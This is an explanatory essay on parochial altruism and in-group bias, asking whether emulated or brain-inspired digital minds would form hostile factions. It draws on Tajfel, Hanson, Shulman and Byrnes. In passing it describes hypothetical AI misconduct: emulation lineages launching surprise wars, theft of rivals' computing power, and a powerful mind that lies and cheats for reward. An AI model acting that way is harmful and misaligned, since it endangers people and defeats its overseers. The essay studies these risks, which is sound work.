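# Parochial Altruism and In-Group Bias Among Digital Minds

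## What parochial altruism is, and which digital minds are meant

Parochial altruism is a pattern of behavior in which people help members of their own group at a cost to themselves and are hostile to people outside it. A soldier who risks his life for his platoon while firing on the other army does both. Psychologists, anthropologists and evolutionary biologists study the pattern because it ties self-sacrifice, which most people admire, to aggression. If engineers one day build minds modeled on the human brain, those minds might inherit the pattern, split into rival camps, and fight each other or humans.

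The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles gave the usual definitions in *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* (2007). Altruism means benefiting fellow group members in a way that leaves oneself worse off. Parochialism means hostility toward individuals outside one's own ethnic, racial or other group. Because both traits leave the person who has them worse off, Choi and Bowles modeled how the two could have evolved together through war. Bernhard and colleagues had already used the phrase "parochial altruism" in the title of a 2006 article on punishment experiments in Papua New Guinea, though writers often credit Choi and Bowles with coining it. Bernhard and colleagues used "parochialism" in a milder sense, to mean a preference for favoring one's own ethnic, racial or language group. Under that definition, a person can be a parochial altruist without wishing anybody ill. Choi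 and Bowles's stricter definition, which includes hostility, is more useful for thinking about conflict.

Altruism and parochialism can occur separately, so there are four types of people, and a football crowd contains all of them. The parochial altruist pays an injured fellow supporter's hospital bill and picks fights with the rival club's fans. The tolerant altruist pays the same bill but happily shares a train home with the rival fans. The parochial non-altruist never gives to the supporters' collection but throws bottles at the visitors' bus. The tolerant non-altruist also keeps his money, but he leaves the rival fans alone.

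### Favoring one's own and harming the others

In-group favoritism and out-group hostility are easy to confuse. Favoritism means treating members of one's own group (the in-group) better than outsiders, with or without any wish to harm outsiders. Hostility is the willingness to harm outsiders, even when one loses something by doing so. Parents who read bedtime stories only to their own children show favoritism without being hostile to the children next door.

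A small allocation problem separates the two. Suppose a woman must choose how many points to give to an anonymous member of her own group and to an anonymous outsider. She can give the member 10 points and the outsider 5, or the member 7 and the outsider 1. She will choose the first option if she only wants her own side to do well, or if she wants both people to do well. The only advantage of the second option is that it increases the member's lead from 5 points to 6, but it leaves the member with 3 fewer points and the outsider with 4 fewer.

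She may not be acting out of malice, but only want her side to win by more. Either way, the outsider is worse off and her own side gets less than it could have. Testing for favoritism without that sacrifice requires a different choice, such as one between 10 for her side and 5 for the outsider, or 7 for each. A person who picks the first option favors her own side, but that choice doesn't show whether she would also accept less for her side to hurt the outsider.

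### The minimal-group experiments

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, used problems of this kind in one of the best-known experiments in his field. A leading explanation of group conflict at the time was Muzafer Sherif's realistic group conflict theory, which held that groups turn on each other because of real conflicts of interest. Tajfel and Turner (1979) granted that the theory had strong evidence behind it, but that evidence left open whether people would also discriminate when they had nothing to fight over.

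In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) designed a situation in which neither self-interest nor old hostility could explain any bias between the groups. *Minimal Group Effect*, an open textbook chapter by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. Boys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or said which paintings by Klee and Kandinsky they preferred. The experimenters then told each boy privately that he was, say, an "overestimator" or a member of the "Klee group". Each boy believed that his label was based on his answers, but the experimenters had assigned it at random. No boy knew who else shared his label. Psychologists call a group created by an arbitrary label, with no shared history or interests, a minimal group.

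Each boy next divided money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by a number and a group. He never gave anything to himself. The choices came in matrices, printed rows of paired payments from which he had to pick one column. Blank (2003), in *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reproduces a standard matrix with thirteen columns. Five of them are enough to show how it works:

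| Payment to a member of one's own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a member of the other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Lead of one's own side | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Both payments together | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |

A boy picks the right-hand end if he wants the most money for his own side or the highest total for the two recipients, although the outsider then gets 6 points more than the insider. He picks the left-hand end if he wants his side to have the largest lead, but his side then gets 12 points fewer than at the right-hand end. The middle column is the fair choice.

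A single choice could be an accident, so the boys also saw the matrix with the two rows exchanged. The right-hand column then gives 25 to their own side and 19 to the other, which serves all of these aims except fairness. Comparing choices in the two versions shows how much the wish for a lead outweighs the wish for gain. Blank numbers the columns from 0 to 12 and gives the example of an imaginary participant. Where the aims agree, he picks column 10. Where they conflict, he picks 10 points for his own side and 7 for the other, which is column 3 on the scale of gain. The "pull" of the lead on gain is therefore 10 − 3 = 7. On the scale of lead, which runs the opposite way, the same choice scores 9, so the pull of gain on the lead is 10 − 9 = 1, and the lead matters far more to him than gain does. Someone who always picks the middle column has a pull of zero in both directions.

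The boys favored their own group. The clearest effect that Tajfel and colleagues found was that the boys tried to make the difference between the groups as large as possible, even when this meant less money for their own side. Age of the Sage's lay summary, *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, describes a control from the first experiment, in which the boys divided the points fairly when the choice did not set one group against the other. Tajfel had already concluded in a 1970 article for general readers, Scientific American's *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, that merely dividing people into groups is apparently enough to trigger discrimination.

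Not everybody discriminates. Blank points out that the fair middle column is often the most common choice, and that an average can hide a sharp division among participants. In his experiment with 32 people, about half mainly chose fairness, seven mainly sought the largest lead for their own group, and six or seven mostly kept the total payment low, which is harder to interpret. The average pull toward a larger lead was 0.67 out of a possible 12, too little to distinguish from zero in such a small sample. The bias is fairly dependable across the wider literature. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found in-group favoritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its strength varied greatly. They also report that reminders of loyalty or competition tend to strengthen the bias and that reminders of equality weaken it.

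The experiments also could not test for altruism, which is part of the definition and requires a participant to give up something of his own. The boys spent the experimenters' money and could not pay themselves, so they lost nothing personally when a choice left their own group with less. Their choices showed favoritism and a willingness to disadvantage outsiders. Later experiments could test for altruism because they let people pay separately to help insiders and to harm outsiders.

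### Minds that run on computers

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whatever its design. The term does not assume that the mind is conscious, and questions of conflict do not depend on whether it is. Holden Karnofsky makes this point in the *Digital People FAQ* on his blog, Cold Takes. He thinks a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious, but argues that even unconscious duplicates of humans would believe themselves conscious and could still spread and set up communities to preserve the values they care about. A faction of such duplicates could do as much damage as a faction of conscious ones.

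The kind of digital mind closest to a human is an emulation, which engineers would make by scanning a particular brain and modeling it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means that work, while an emulation does so by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it did not.

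Nobody has come close to emulating a human. In September 2025, when Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field, complete wiring diagrams at the level of single synapses existed only for small animals, chiefly the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece was one cubic millimeter of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece was about the same size, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. No team had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once; the closest recordings covered about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm. Models of the worm reproduced some basic behaviors in a simulated body, and models of the whole fly brain predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Some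 groups had run simulations near the scale of a human brain, but these were feasibility tests that used simplified neurons. Most models also left out neuromodulation, the chemical signaling that changes how whole circuits respond. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm diagram to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Recording living mammalian brains cell by cell is a harder problem, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to remain so for the foreseeable future.

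Even if engineers never copy a complete brain, they might build a brain-inspired mind by copying some of the human brain's parts or principles and designing the rest themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a hope that AI systems with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values. The worry about factions rests on the same premise, because if human-like structure brings human decency, it may also bring human tribalism. Which traits carry over depends heavily on which parts the designers copy.

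Language-model agents, unlike the other two kinds, already exist in large numbers. Such an agent uses a model trained on human text to choose its actions, often among other agents of the same kind. It has no copied circuits, so any human group bias in it would have to come from the text, later training or its situation. As in the diary example, an agent may talk like a partisan because partisans wrote much of what it learned from. That alone does not show that it has whatever makes a human partisan accept a loss to hurt an opponent. Researchers have begun to run versions of Tajfel's experiment on such agents.

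### Where one group might end and another begin

Human groups form around language, religion, nation and much else. Digital minds could also form groups around lineage, architecture or ownership. A lineage is all the copies and edited descendants of one original digital mind. In Karnofsky's picture, a fresh copy thinks just like the person it came from and then drifts away as its experiences accumulate, so a lineage might be like a very close family that grows less close with time. Architecture is the design of the mind. Emulations might side with emulations, or agents built on one company's model with others built on the same model. The owner is the person, company or state that controls the minds or the computers they run on. Ownership could create very strong ties, because minds may depend on their owner to keep existing. Even in Karnofsky's optimistic scenario, where digital people have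 full legal rights, once their first long contract expires they exist only as long as a server's owner runs them.

These boundaries need not coincide. Suppose two copies of one engineer work for rival shipping companies. They share a lineage and an architecture but not an owner, and it is unclear which tie would matter more to them if the companies came into conflict. A boundary also does not by itself create a faction, which is a group whose members support one another against rival groups in the same population. Much may depend on group norms, the behavior that members of a group are repeatedly seen to follow, and a lineage could as easily have a norm of treating strangers fairly as one of suspecting them. However, the boys in Tajfel's experiments favored their own group even when only a painter's name distinguished it from the other. If digital minds resembled them, a difference in version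 number might be enough to produce the same bias.

Views differ on whether digital minds would share human factionalism. One view is that minds modeled on the human brain would inherit it, because loyalty to insiders and hostility to outsiders are part of how that brain handles social life. A second is that the two traits are separable, so designers could keep the loyalty and leave out the hostility. A third is that it matters little whether the minds are modeled on the brain, because competition for computers, energy and control would create factions among any minds that can be copied.

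## The case that brain-inspired minds would inherit human factionalism

One argument for expecting digital minds to take sides as readily as the boys in Tajfel's experiments is that they could inherit the tendency from human brains, which predispose people to stand by their own group and distrust others. Engineers who copied a brain without understanding it would copy that predisposition too, because they could not find it to remove it. They could then run a thousand copies with the same memories, tastes and temperament. Those copies would see one another as a group without being assigned to one by an experimenter, as Tajfel's boys were.

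Most of the material for this case comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) and Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Hanson's book describes a whole society of emulations, including its cities and wars, and loyalty among copies is only one of its subjects. Shulman's paper is mainly about that loyalty. Readers who conclude that it would lead to hatred between groups of copies are largely drawing their own inference.

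### What a copied brain would keep

An emulation would begin with the original person's memories, personality traits and values, according to *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018). The paper is about whom to upload first, since the character of the first emulations could magnify or soften the technology's side effects. Careful selection might also reduce group bias. About half of the people in Blank's small experiment mainly chose fairness, and engineers could look for people like them. But being fair with points in a laboratory is a weak guide to how someone behaves when their own group is threatened. Employers may also have other priorities. Hanson expects the market to favor productive people, who in his view tend to be agreeable and conscientious, but selecting for productivity doesn't test how people treat outsiders.

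Hanson assumes that engineers will still understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of useful changes to an emulation. He thinks that some inclinations might weaken, such as those for art, sex or parenting, but that emulations would be unlikely to lose any large human capacity completely. He expects the most entrenched features to last longest. These support social interaction, embody shared standards and are common to most mammals.

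Group loyalty fits that description fairly well. Hostility to outsiders fits only if it also helps hold social life together, which is an inference from Hanson's general rule. His examples also allow the opposite result, since engineers who could turn down the wish to have children might also be able to turn down the wish to hurt rivals.

Whether an emulation would inherit human group bias therefore depends largely on how much engineers would have to learn about the brain before they could build one. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists this as a question for further research. Engineers might build the first working emulation by reproducing the brain's low-level activity, with little understanding of how that activity produces thought, as Anders Sandberg and Bostrom described in 2008. Group bias would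 then survive by default. Alternatively, the work might draw heavily on advanced cognitive neuroscience, as Ken Hayworth has described. Engineers might then learn enough to find the circuits behind group bias, if it has circuits of its own. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that designers of brain-like minds could choose which built-in social drives to include.

Complete emulations may also come too late to matter. Experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect them soon, if ever, and thought they would probably arrive in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence. Brain-inspired minds could come before emulations. Participants at a 2011 AI workshop put the chance of this at 85 percent, although *Futures with Digital Minds* also notes how little anybody knows about building such systems.

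In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried that research on emulation would help AI developers build brain-inspired designs before they understood them. He also doubted that even an emulation would inherit all human motivations, and thought it might inherit the darker ones. This suggests that a partial copy could be more factional than a complete one, because it might reproduce the human tendency to favor allies without whatever restrains that tendency in most people. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar concern that AI developers could take over partial brain emulations for their own purposes, but acknowledges that this may be harder than it assumes.

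### Why copies would trust one another

Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan, which is close to a lineage. He predicts that most wages would go to the thousand most productive clans, each known by a single name such as "John". A new copy has the same memories and mental habits as the mind it came from, and Hanson expects members to trust their clan more than people now trust their families or identical twins.

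Such a clan would be an organization as well as a family. Its members would borrow, negotiate wages, buy goods and take part in politics together, and share legal liability. If a John in one city botched a bridge, Johns everywhere might have to pay. The clan could also use statistics on how similar copies had fared to coach each member through a voice in his head. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of notes about a world of human clones, adds that accumulating trade secrets would push clans to become institutions. To stay united, Hanson's clans would keep their members from arguing or competing with each other, and mostly from meeting face to face.

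He predicts less rivalry between clans than this picture might suggest. The leading clans would discriminate against less common ones but know each other very well, so the division would be more between famous and obscure clans than between each clan and all the others. Nepotism would be a worse problem than it is in today's families. Shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high lobbying costs. Most of this is in-group favoritism. Shifting coalitions leave little room for hereditary enemies, and clan members can prefer to hire each other without wishing other clans harm.

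Hanson gives reasons to expect both more war and less among emulations. They would be poor, which suggests more war, but most would be old in subjective years and would prefer peace to excitement. Big cities would mean fewer small wars and more big ones. Emulations need not fear death as humans do, but they would still fear war's destruction. They would also have new ways to trust outsiders. For example, if an emulation named Mary has secret evidence that John's firm should accept her offer, she and John can each put a temporary copy of themselves into a sealed computer that can send out only a yes or a no. Mary's copy explains everything, John's copy decides whether it agrees, and John receives the answer without learning the secret.

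Institutions could hold the clans back too. Hanson's blog post *Cooperate or Specialize* compares them with the family clans of farming societies, which cooperated closely but kept people from moving to cities, changing jobs and treating other families fairly. Industrial economies had to suppress those clans to grow. Hanson expects emulation firms and cities to watch for nepotism and to avoid relying on any one clan. These precautions could help keep the peace, but expecting them also gives considerable support to the case for inheritance, since nobody would need to guard against clan loyalty unless it were strong.

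Hanson reaches these predictions by assuming that emulations are cheap and then applying standard social science repeatedly, so an early error can make the later conclusions wrong. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* draws heavily on the book, but he finds it too specific in many places and does not expect a real world of digital people to have much in common with it. Emulations also may not be cheap. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each one would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 data-center chips and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, so a clan of a thousand would cost $20 million to $80 million an hour. At that price, large clans would have to wait until computing became far cheaper.

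### Copies that die for their lineage

Shulman expects much stronger loyalty among copies than Hanson does. He argues that emulations would tend to form superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

People work better when they are rested and undistracted, so an employer could routinely save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times on tasks that take less than about an hour. An emulation that cared only about itself would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion because another member would carry on.

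Shulman sees the beginnings of this willingness in attitudes that some people already hold. Followers of the philosopher Derek Parfit think that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and they might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a party. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys his body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that he dies. Shulman notes that the survey asked about a copy that replaces the person, not one that exists alongside him.

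Other people would accept death for a cause without believing that they would survive it. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her projects. Even a person who cares only about her own future copies has a reason to make them loyal to one another. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A's wishes are likely to be best served when B and C care equally about each other. A could use training and psychological experiments to make them do so.

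His most alarming example is a war between two powers, one of superorganisms and one of self-concerned individuals. Either could destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's own population. Each self-concerned individual would therefore face a 90 percent chance of death, which is a strong reason not to attack. The superorganisms would treat the loss like any other round of deletions and use the spoils of war to build hardware for replacements. Suppose a million emulations attacked and 100,000 survived. If their hardware then doubled every three weeks, they would be back to a million in about ten weeks.

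The attackers in Shulman's argument need not hate anyone. They can strike because they can withstand the losses, and the only gain he mentions is the spoils. Their behavior would still meet the definition of out-group hostility, since they would harm outsiders while their own side took enormous losses. But the argument would need a further motive, inherited from the human brain, to predict anything like human enmity. It also rests largely on competition, which might favor loyal lineages even if they were not modeled on humans. Shulman applied it to copied intelligent programs in general in a January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

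The same loyalty could help keep the peace. Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other but want to ban a dangerous technology. Each government is staffed by copies from its own superorganism. The states form inspection teams with copies from both sides. Any inspector can raise the alarm independently, and all messages are short and public so that nobody can hide a code in them. Unlike human inspectors, the copies regularly return to an earlier saved state, which keeps them from using what they learn about a country to plan an attack on it.

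*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) identifies a more ordinary source of conflict, the theft of computing power. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time. If processor time is easy to steal, they think emulation is more likely to destabilize relations between human states. Their conclusion is about states, but the same problem could arise between lineages of emulations. Emulations need processor time as humans need food and shelter, and a lineage that stole a rival's computers could use them to run more of its own members. Each lineage would then have a reason to fear the others, and a defensive measure by one might look like preparation for an attack. This real threat could reinforce any suspicion of outsiders that emulations inherited from humans.

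Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, more tentatively, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. This counts against the worry about copying brains that nobody understands. A large and varied first population could make it harder for any single lineage to dominate, though it would also contain more lineages that could come into conflict.

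### Copies that quarrel or drift apart

People who expect copies of one person to be loyal to each other may overlook how badly the copies could get along. Two copies of John would want the same job and the same apartment, and each would know exactly how to annoy the other. Hanson predicts that clans of copies would keep their members from arguing and competing, which would hardly be necessary if copies always agreed.

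Copies would also drift apart as their experiences differed, and Shulman acknowledges that their values might change as a result. In his blog reply *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that superorganisms would grow very large. He argues that values stay more consistent within one brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation, because parts of a large system that adapt to local conditions tend to change their values separately. If one copy of John becomes a surgeon and another becomes a bond trader, they will learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with both skills. Hanson grants that workers copied from the same highly trained emulation would find it somewhat easier to agree, but he sees no reason to expect much more unity on a larger scale.

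One answer, already in Shulman's paper, is to delete each copy before it has time to change and start again from the saved state. Karnofsky describes something similar for whole communities, where software could return a virtual environment and everybody in it to an earlier state if, say, a different leader or religion became dominant. Hanson objects that a lineage run this way would innovate much less. The single version that does best on average across all tasks may be much worse than a specialist at each one. He also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains that Shulman expects from shared values, so a lineage might lose a lot by enforcing uniform loyalty and gain little.

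The case for inheritance does not require uniform loyalty within a lineage, because drift between copies could change where the factions divide without ending factionalism. Human groups have never needed members who agree on everything, and brothers who quarrel still take each other's side against the neighbors. If a lineage split, each branch would still consist of minds with human group psychology, and each would have a rival it knew very well. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. He also thinks that most emulations, secure in their clan, would focus their energy on identifying with their job, team and associates.

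Fifty thousand copies split among a thousand teams might quarrel more often than one united lineage, but no single quarrel would have all fifty thousand fighting on the same side. Cross-cutting ties could also weaken the factions, since the surgeon and the trader might each be reluctant to fight friends and colleagues in other clans. And the defender's reply works only if the copies inherited a readiness to turn on outsiders as well as to stand together.

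## The case that hostility to outsiders can be left out

A brain-inspired mind, unlike an emulation, need not inherit hostility to outsiders. Its designers could copy how the brain learns and keep the drives that make people kind, but leave out whatever makes people enjoy an enemy's pain.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Tony Zador gave a simple version of the argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published on Scientific American's website in 2019. They wrote that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate, but "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination ..." They argued that because AI never had to evolve, it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. LeCun later told the journalist Billy Perrigo that evolution gave some humans this drive because they are a social species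 with hierarchies, while orangutans have no use for it because they are not social. He also said that humans set the goals of AI systems.

Wanting to dominate is different from wanting to hurt outsiders, since an ambitious manager can want to run her firm without wishing its rivals ill. LeCun's reasoning applies to hostility only if hostility evolved too. It also has a gap for brain-inspired minds, because the human brain did evolve, and engineers who copy it might copy its evolved drives. Filling that gap means working out where in the brain those drives are and whether engineers could copy the rest without them. Steven Byrnes has made the most detailed attempt.

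### A part that learns and a part that supplies the drives

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts from random settings and acquires everything a person knows over a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its genetically specified circuits supply the innate drives.

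Byrnes compares the drives to the reward function in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries things and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. The reward function is the rule that determines what earns one. In the brain, that rule makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. A child uses her Learning Subsystem to work out where the biscuits are and how to reach the shelf, but she wants the biscuits because of her Steering Subsystem. With a different reward function, the same ability to learn would serve different goals.

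Programmers could write any reward function they liked for a brain-inspired mind. They could install a human drive, such as curiosity or kindness to friends, or one that no animal has, such as a wish to predict stock prices correctly (Byrnes, *Two subsystems*, 2022). The mind would have only the innate drives that somebody built in. LeCun finds this reassuring, but Byrnes expects such minds to have radically non-human and dangerous motives unless people work to prevent it, and he has criticized LeCun for dismissing the danger.

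### How the same person can be a friend or an enemy

Genes have no obvious way to build a drive that concerns other people. Suppose Ann learns that her colleague Zoe is miserable. Ann's Learning Subsystem stores this fact in a form that developed during her lifetime, so no circuit laid down by genes could recognize it directly.

Byrnes proposes a solution in which innate detectors in Ann's brain respond to human faces, voices and gaits by switching on a signal that she is thinking of another person. Through learned associations, the same signal also comes on when Ann only thinks about Zoe. For a fraction of a second, it draws Ann's attention away from her own bodily feelings, so any feeling her cortex represents at that moment is probably Zoe's, or at least what Ann takes Zoe to be feeling. Ann's brain has already learned to translate such activity into a simple signal of her own pleasure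 or displeasure, and it can now do the same for Zoe's.

Ann's feelings then depend on a setting that Byrnes calls the friend/enemy parameter. If it is positive, Ann finds Zoe's misery unpleasant and Zoe's relief pleasant. If it is negative, these reactions reverse, so Ann enjoys Zoe's misery. An extremely negative setting prompts an immediate physical attack. The reaction also grows with the importance of the encounter, so a boss's mood affects Ann more than a neighbor's.

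As a rough illustration, suppose Ann's reward is the product of the three quantities. If Zoe's feeling is −3 and the importance of the encounter is 2, a friend setting of +1 gives Ann a reward of −6. This is a punishment, so she will want to cheer Zoe up. An enemy setting of −1 gives her +6, so she will want Zoe to stay miserable.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts these rewards into four kinds, according to whether the other person seems a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about oneself at the time:

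| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting friends to like and admire one |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

Experience changes the setting, as when a hungry person starts to see somebody who feeds them as a friend. The setting can also change within a second or two, depending on what a person pays attention to. Byrnes imagines somebody saying that it was catastrophic that Genghis Khan killed all those people, but that he was a talented leader. He suggests that Khan feels like an enemy to the speaker during the first half of the sentence and like a friend during the second.

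Byrnes writes about individuals, but his account extends fairly easily to groups. He thinks people will probably feel like friends if they resemble those who have made one's life better, and like enemies if they resemble those who have made it worse. This effect could be extreme among digital minds, because copies resemble each other almost perfectly. If one copy of an engineer cheated a digital mind that had human drives, every copy of that engineer might come to feel like an enemy.

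In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes wants designers to consider versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, but thinks that the two hostile rewards "can and should be omitted". The easy way to omit them is to keep the friend/enemy parameter permanently above zero. He thinks such a mind could still stand up to bullies, out of sympathy for their victims. It would also have no innate reason to choose 7 points for its own side and 1 for the outsider over 10 for its own side and 5 for the outsider, because the outsider's loss would give it no pleasure.

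Much of this is still hypothesis, and the paper was still a preprint in its May 2026 version. Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems but calls his specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He guesses that the friend/enemy setting is somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. The animal evidence he cites is mostly about kindness. Rats will free a trapped rat if they feel friendly toward it, but Byrnes could find no evidence on whether they go out of their way to spite rats they hate.

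### What designers would need

Designers can keep hostility to outsiders out of digital minds only if they can locate the drive behind it, cooperation survives without that drive, and nobody gains from putting it back.

There is some reason to think engineers could locate the circuit that produces hostility. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes cites rodent studies that he thinks clearly show that groups of neurons, especially in the hypothalamus, can control innate social reactions. He also suspects that different groups of cells produce the friendly and the hostile rewards. Engineers who wanted to edit an emulation would have to find those cells. Designers who write a reward function from scratch have no hostile circuit to remove, but they need to understand the friendly one well enough to write it themselves. Byrnes says nobody yet knows what code would produce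 good social motives.

It is less clear whether cooperation would survive, even on Byrnes's account. In his model, people learn to recognize feelings in others from their own feelings. A mind that had never felt spite might therefore fail to recognize it in others, and leaving out any major human emotion could disrupt empathy more generally. Byrnes suggests that designers might have to include a very small amount of spite, or include it only during training, unless they can find a workaround that doesn't imitate the brain. Human loyalty might also depend on having a rival, and only evidence from human groups can settle whether it does.

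### Learning to hate without a drive to hate

A mind without an innate drive to hurt outsiders might still learn to hurt them. Children take on their parents' feuds, and a digital mind could take on those of its owners or of other minds.

Byrnes gives a partial answer in *Social drives 1*. The brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward. Someone who tries a new hobby and finds it miserable every time will give it up. By the same reasoning, a mind that copied its owner's hatred but got no reward from it would stop hating.

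But such a mind could still find hostility rewarding, because Approval Reward would make it want the people it admires to think well of it. In his 2026 *Notes*, Byrnes explains how a man named Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends and favorite celebrities all love wine. If they all despised a rival town instead, Bob could come to take pride in despising it too, without any innate pleasure in its people's suffering. Byrnes observes that some people take pride in their compassion and others in their viciousness.

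Byrnes thinks that designers could choose whom the mind admires, which parents of teenagers cannot do. This would help if they chose tolerant people. However, the mind would keep learning after it left their supervision, and it might find that it could gain by attacking a rival. Byrnes's remark about bullies also implies a risk, because a mind that can fight a bully without spite can also fight an innocent competitor without spite if it has something to gain.

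Holding the friend/enemy parameter above zero would remove one cause of hostility but leave others in place. That could still be a large improvement, because a mind that enjoys its enemy's losses may keep fighting even when it loses more than it gains, whereas a mind that fights only for gain will usually stop.

### Minds that care about nobody

Leaving out too many social drives could produce something worse than a partisan, which at least cares about its own side. Byrnes agrees. The scenario in his 2026 *Notes* begins with a brain-inspired mind that is already powerful and doesn't care about human welfare. It lies and cheats to get reward, and its programmers don't know how to fix it.

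Some researchers are more hopeful that care would develop without a special drive. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy, meaning responding to other people's emotions as if they were one's own, arises naturally from the way brains learn about reward. Byrnes disputes this in *Against empathy-by-default*, arguing that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, as when somebody likes feta but not tofu. A brain could likewise learn that its own pain matters and that a stranger's does not. If Byrnes is right, designers cannot count on kindness to develop just because they left out the hostile drives.

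Byrnes replies to the objection by proposing to build in Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward together. Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous, because a powerful mind that wanted only to maximize pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward counters this by leading people to respect others' wishes and take pride in being honest. But the wish for approval might restrain a mind only while it could be caught and shamed. Byrnes goes back and forth on this but concludes that some forms of pride could survive a great imbalance of power, though only if designers set the mind up correctly.

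Sympathy also has to extend to other digital minds. In humans, the innate detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and Byrnes would tune an artificial mind's detectors to people. Another digital mind, with no face or voice, might not trigger them. Two lineages built this way could be kind to humans but indifferent to each other. Sympathy also gives people a motive to look away, because another's suffering is unpleasant to watch. Byrnes lists ways people escape this discomfort. They can see the sufferer as an enemy, which a permanently positive setting would prevent, but they can also ignore the sufferer, see him as unimportant or decide that he is really fine.

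### Owners who want partisans

LeCun's statement that "we set their goals" leaves open who "we" are. Perrigo suggested to him that people with an urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. Such people might also own digital minds. A government at war might want soldiers who hate the enemy, and a company might want negotiators whom no rival could win over. Byrnes's methods would work for these owners as well as for anyone else. In his 2026 *Notes*, he suggests controlling whose approval a mind wants by using software that recognizes people in videos. Programmers could choose a broad sample of humanity or one political party's leaders.

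Most owners would have good reason to give their digital minds favoritism without hostility. A negotiator who enjoyed a rival's losses would turn down deals that helped her employer because they also helped the rival. An owner who wanted a rival beaten could use a mind that planned the fight calmly and stopped when fighting no longer served the owner. But a reputation for spite is sometimes useful. If everyone knows that a state's digital soldiers will retaliate even when retaliation is ruinous, other states have a strong reason not to attack it. An army that retaliates only when doing so benefits the state cannot make that threat as convincingly.

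Restoring hostility might also take very little work. If one team removes it by holding a single parameter above zero, another team with the same code can let the parameter go negative again. Byrnes assumes that once one group has built a brain-inspired mind, many others will follow within a year or two, perhaps within months. He says most people now working toward such minds are strongly committed to publishing their ideas and code. He also expects competition to push builders toward replacing generous minds with selfish, ruthless ones. A careful designer could keep spite out of the minds she builds, but keeping it out of all minds would take some form of international enforcement, which doesn't exist in the scenario Byrnes is planning for.

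## The case that competition would create factions in any copyable minds

Suppose every designer left out the drive to hurt outsiders, but some digital minds still helped their own copies a little more than anyone else. If that help let the copies earn more, and their owners spent the earnings on further copies, then after enough rounds of copying most minds would descend from the loyal ones. Group loyalty would then be common even though nobody had copied it from a human brain.

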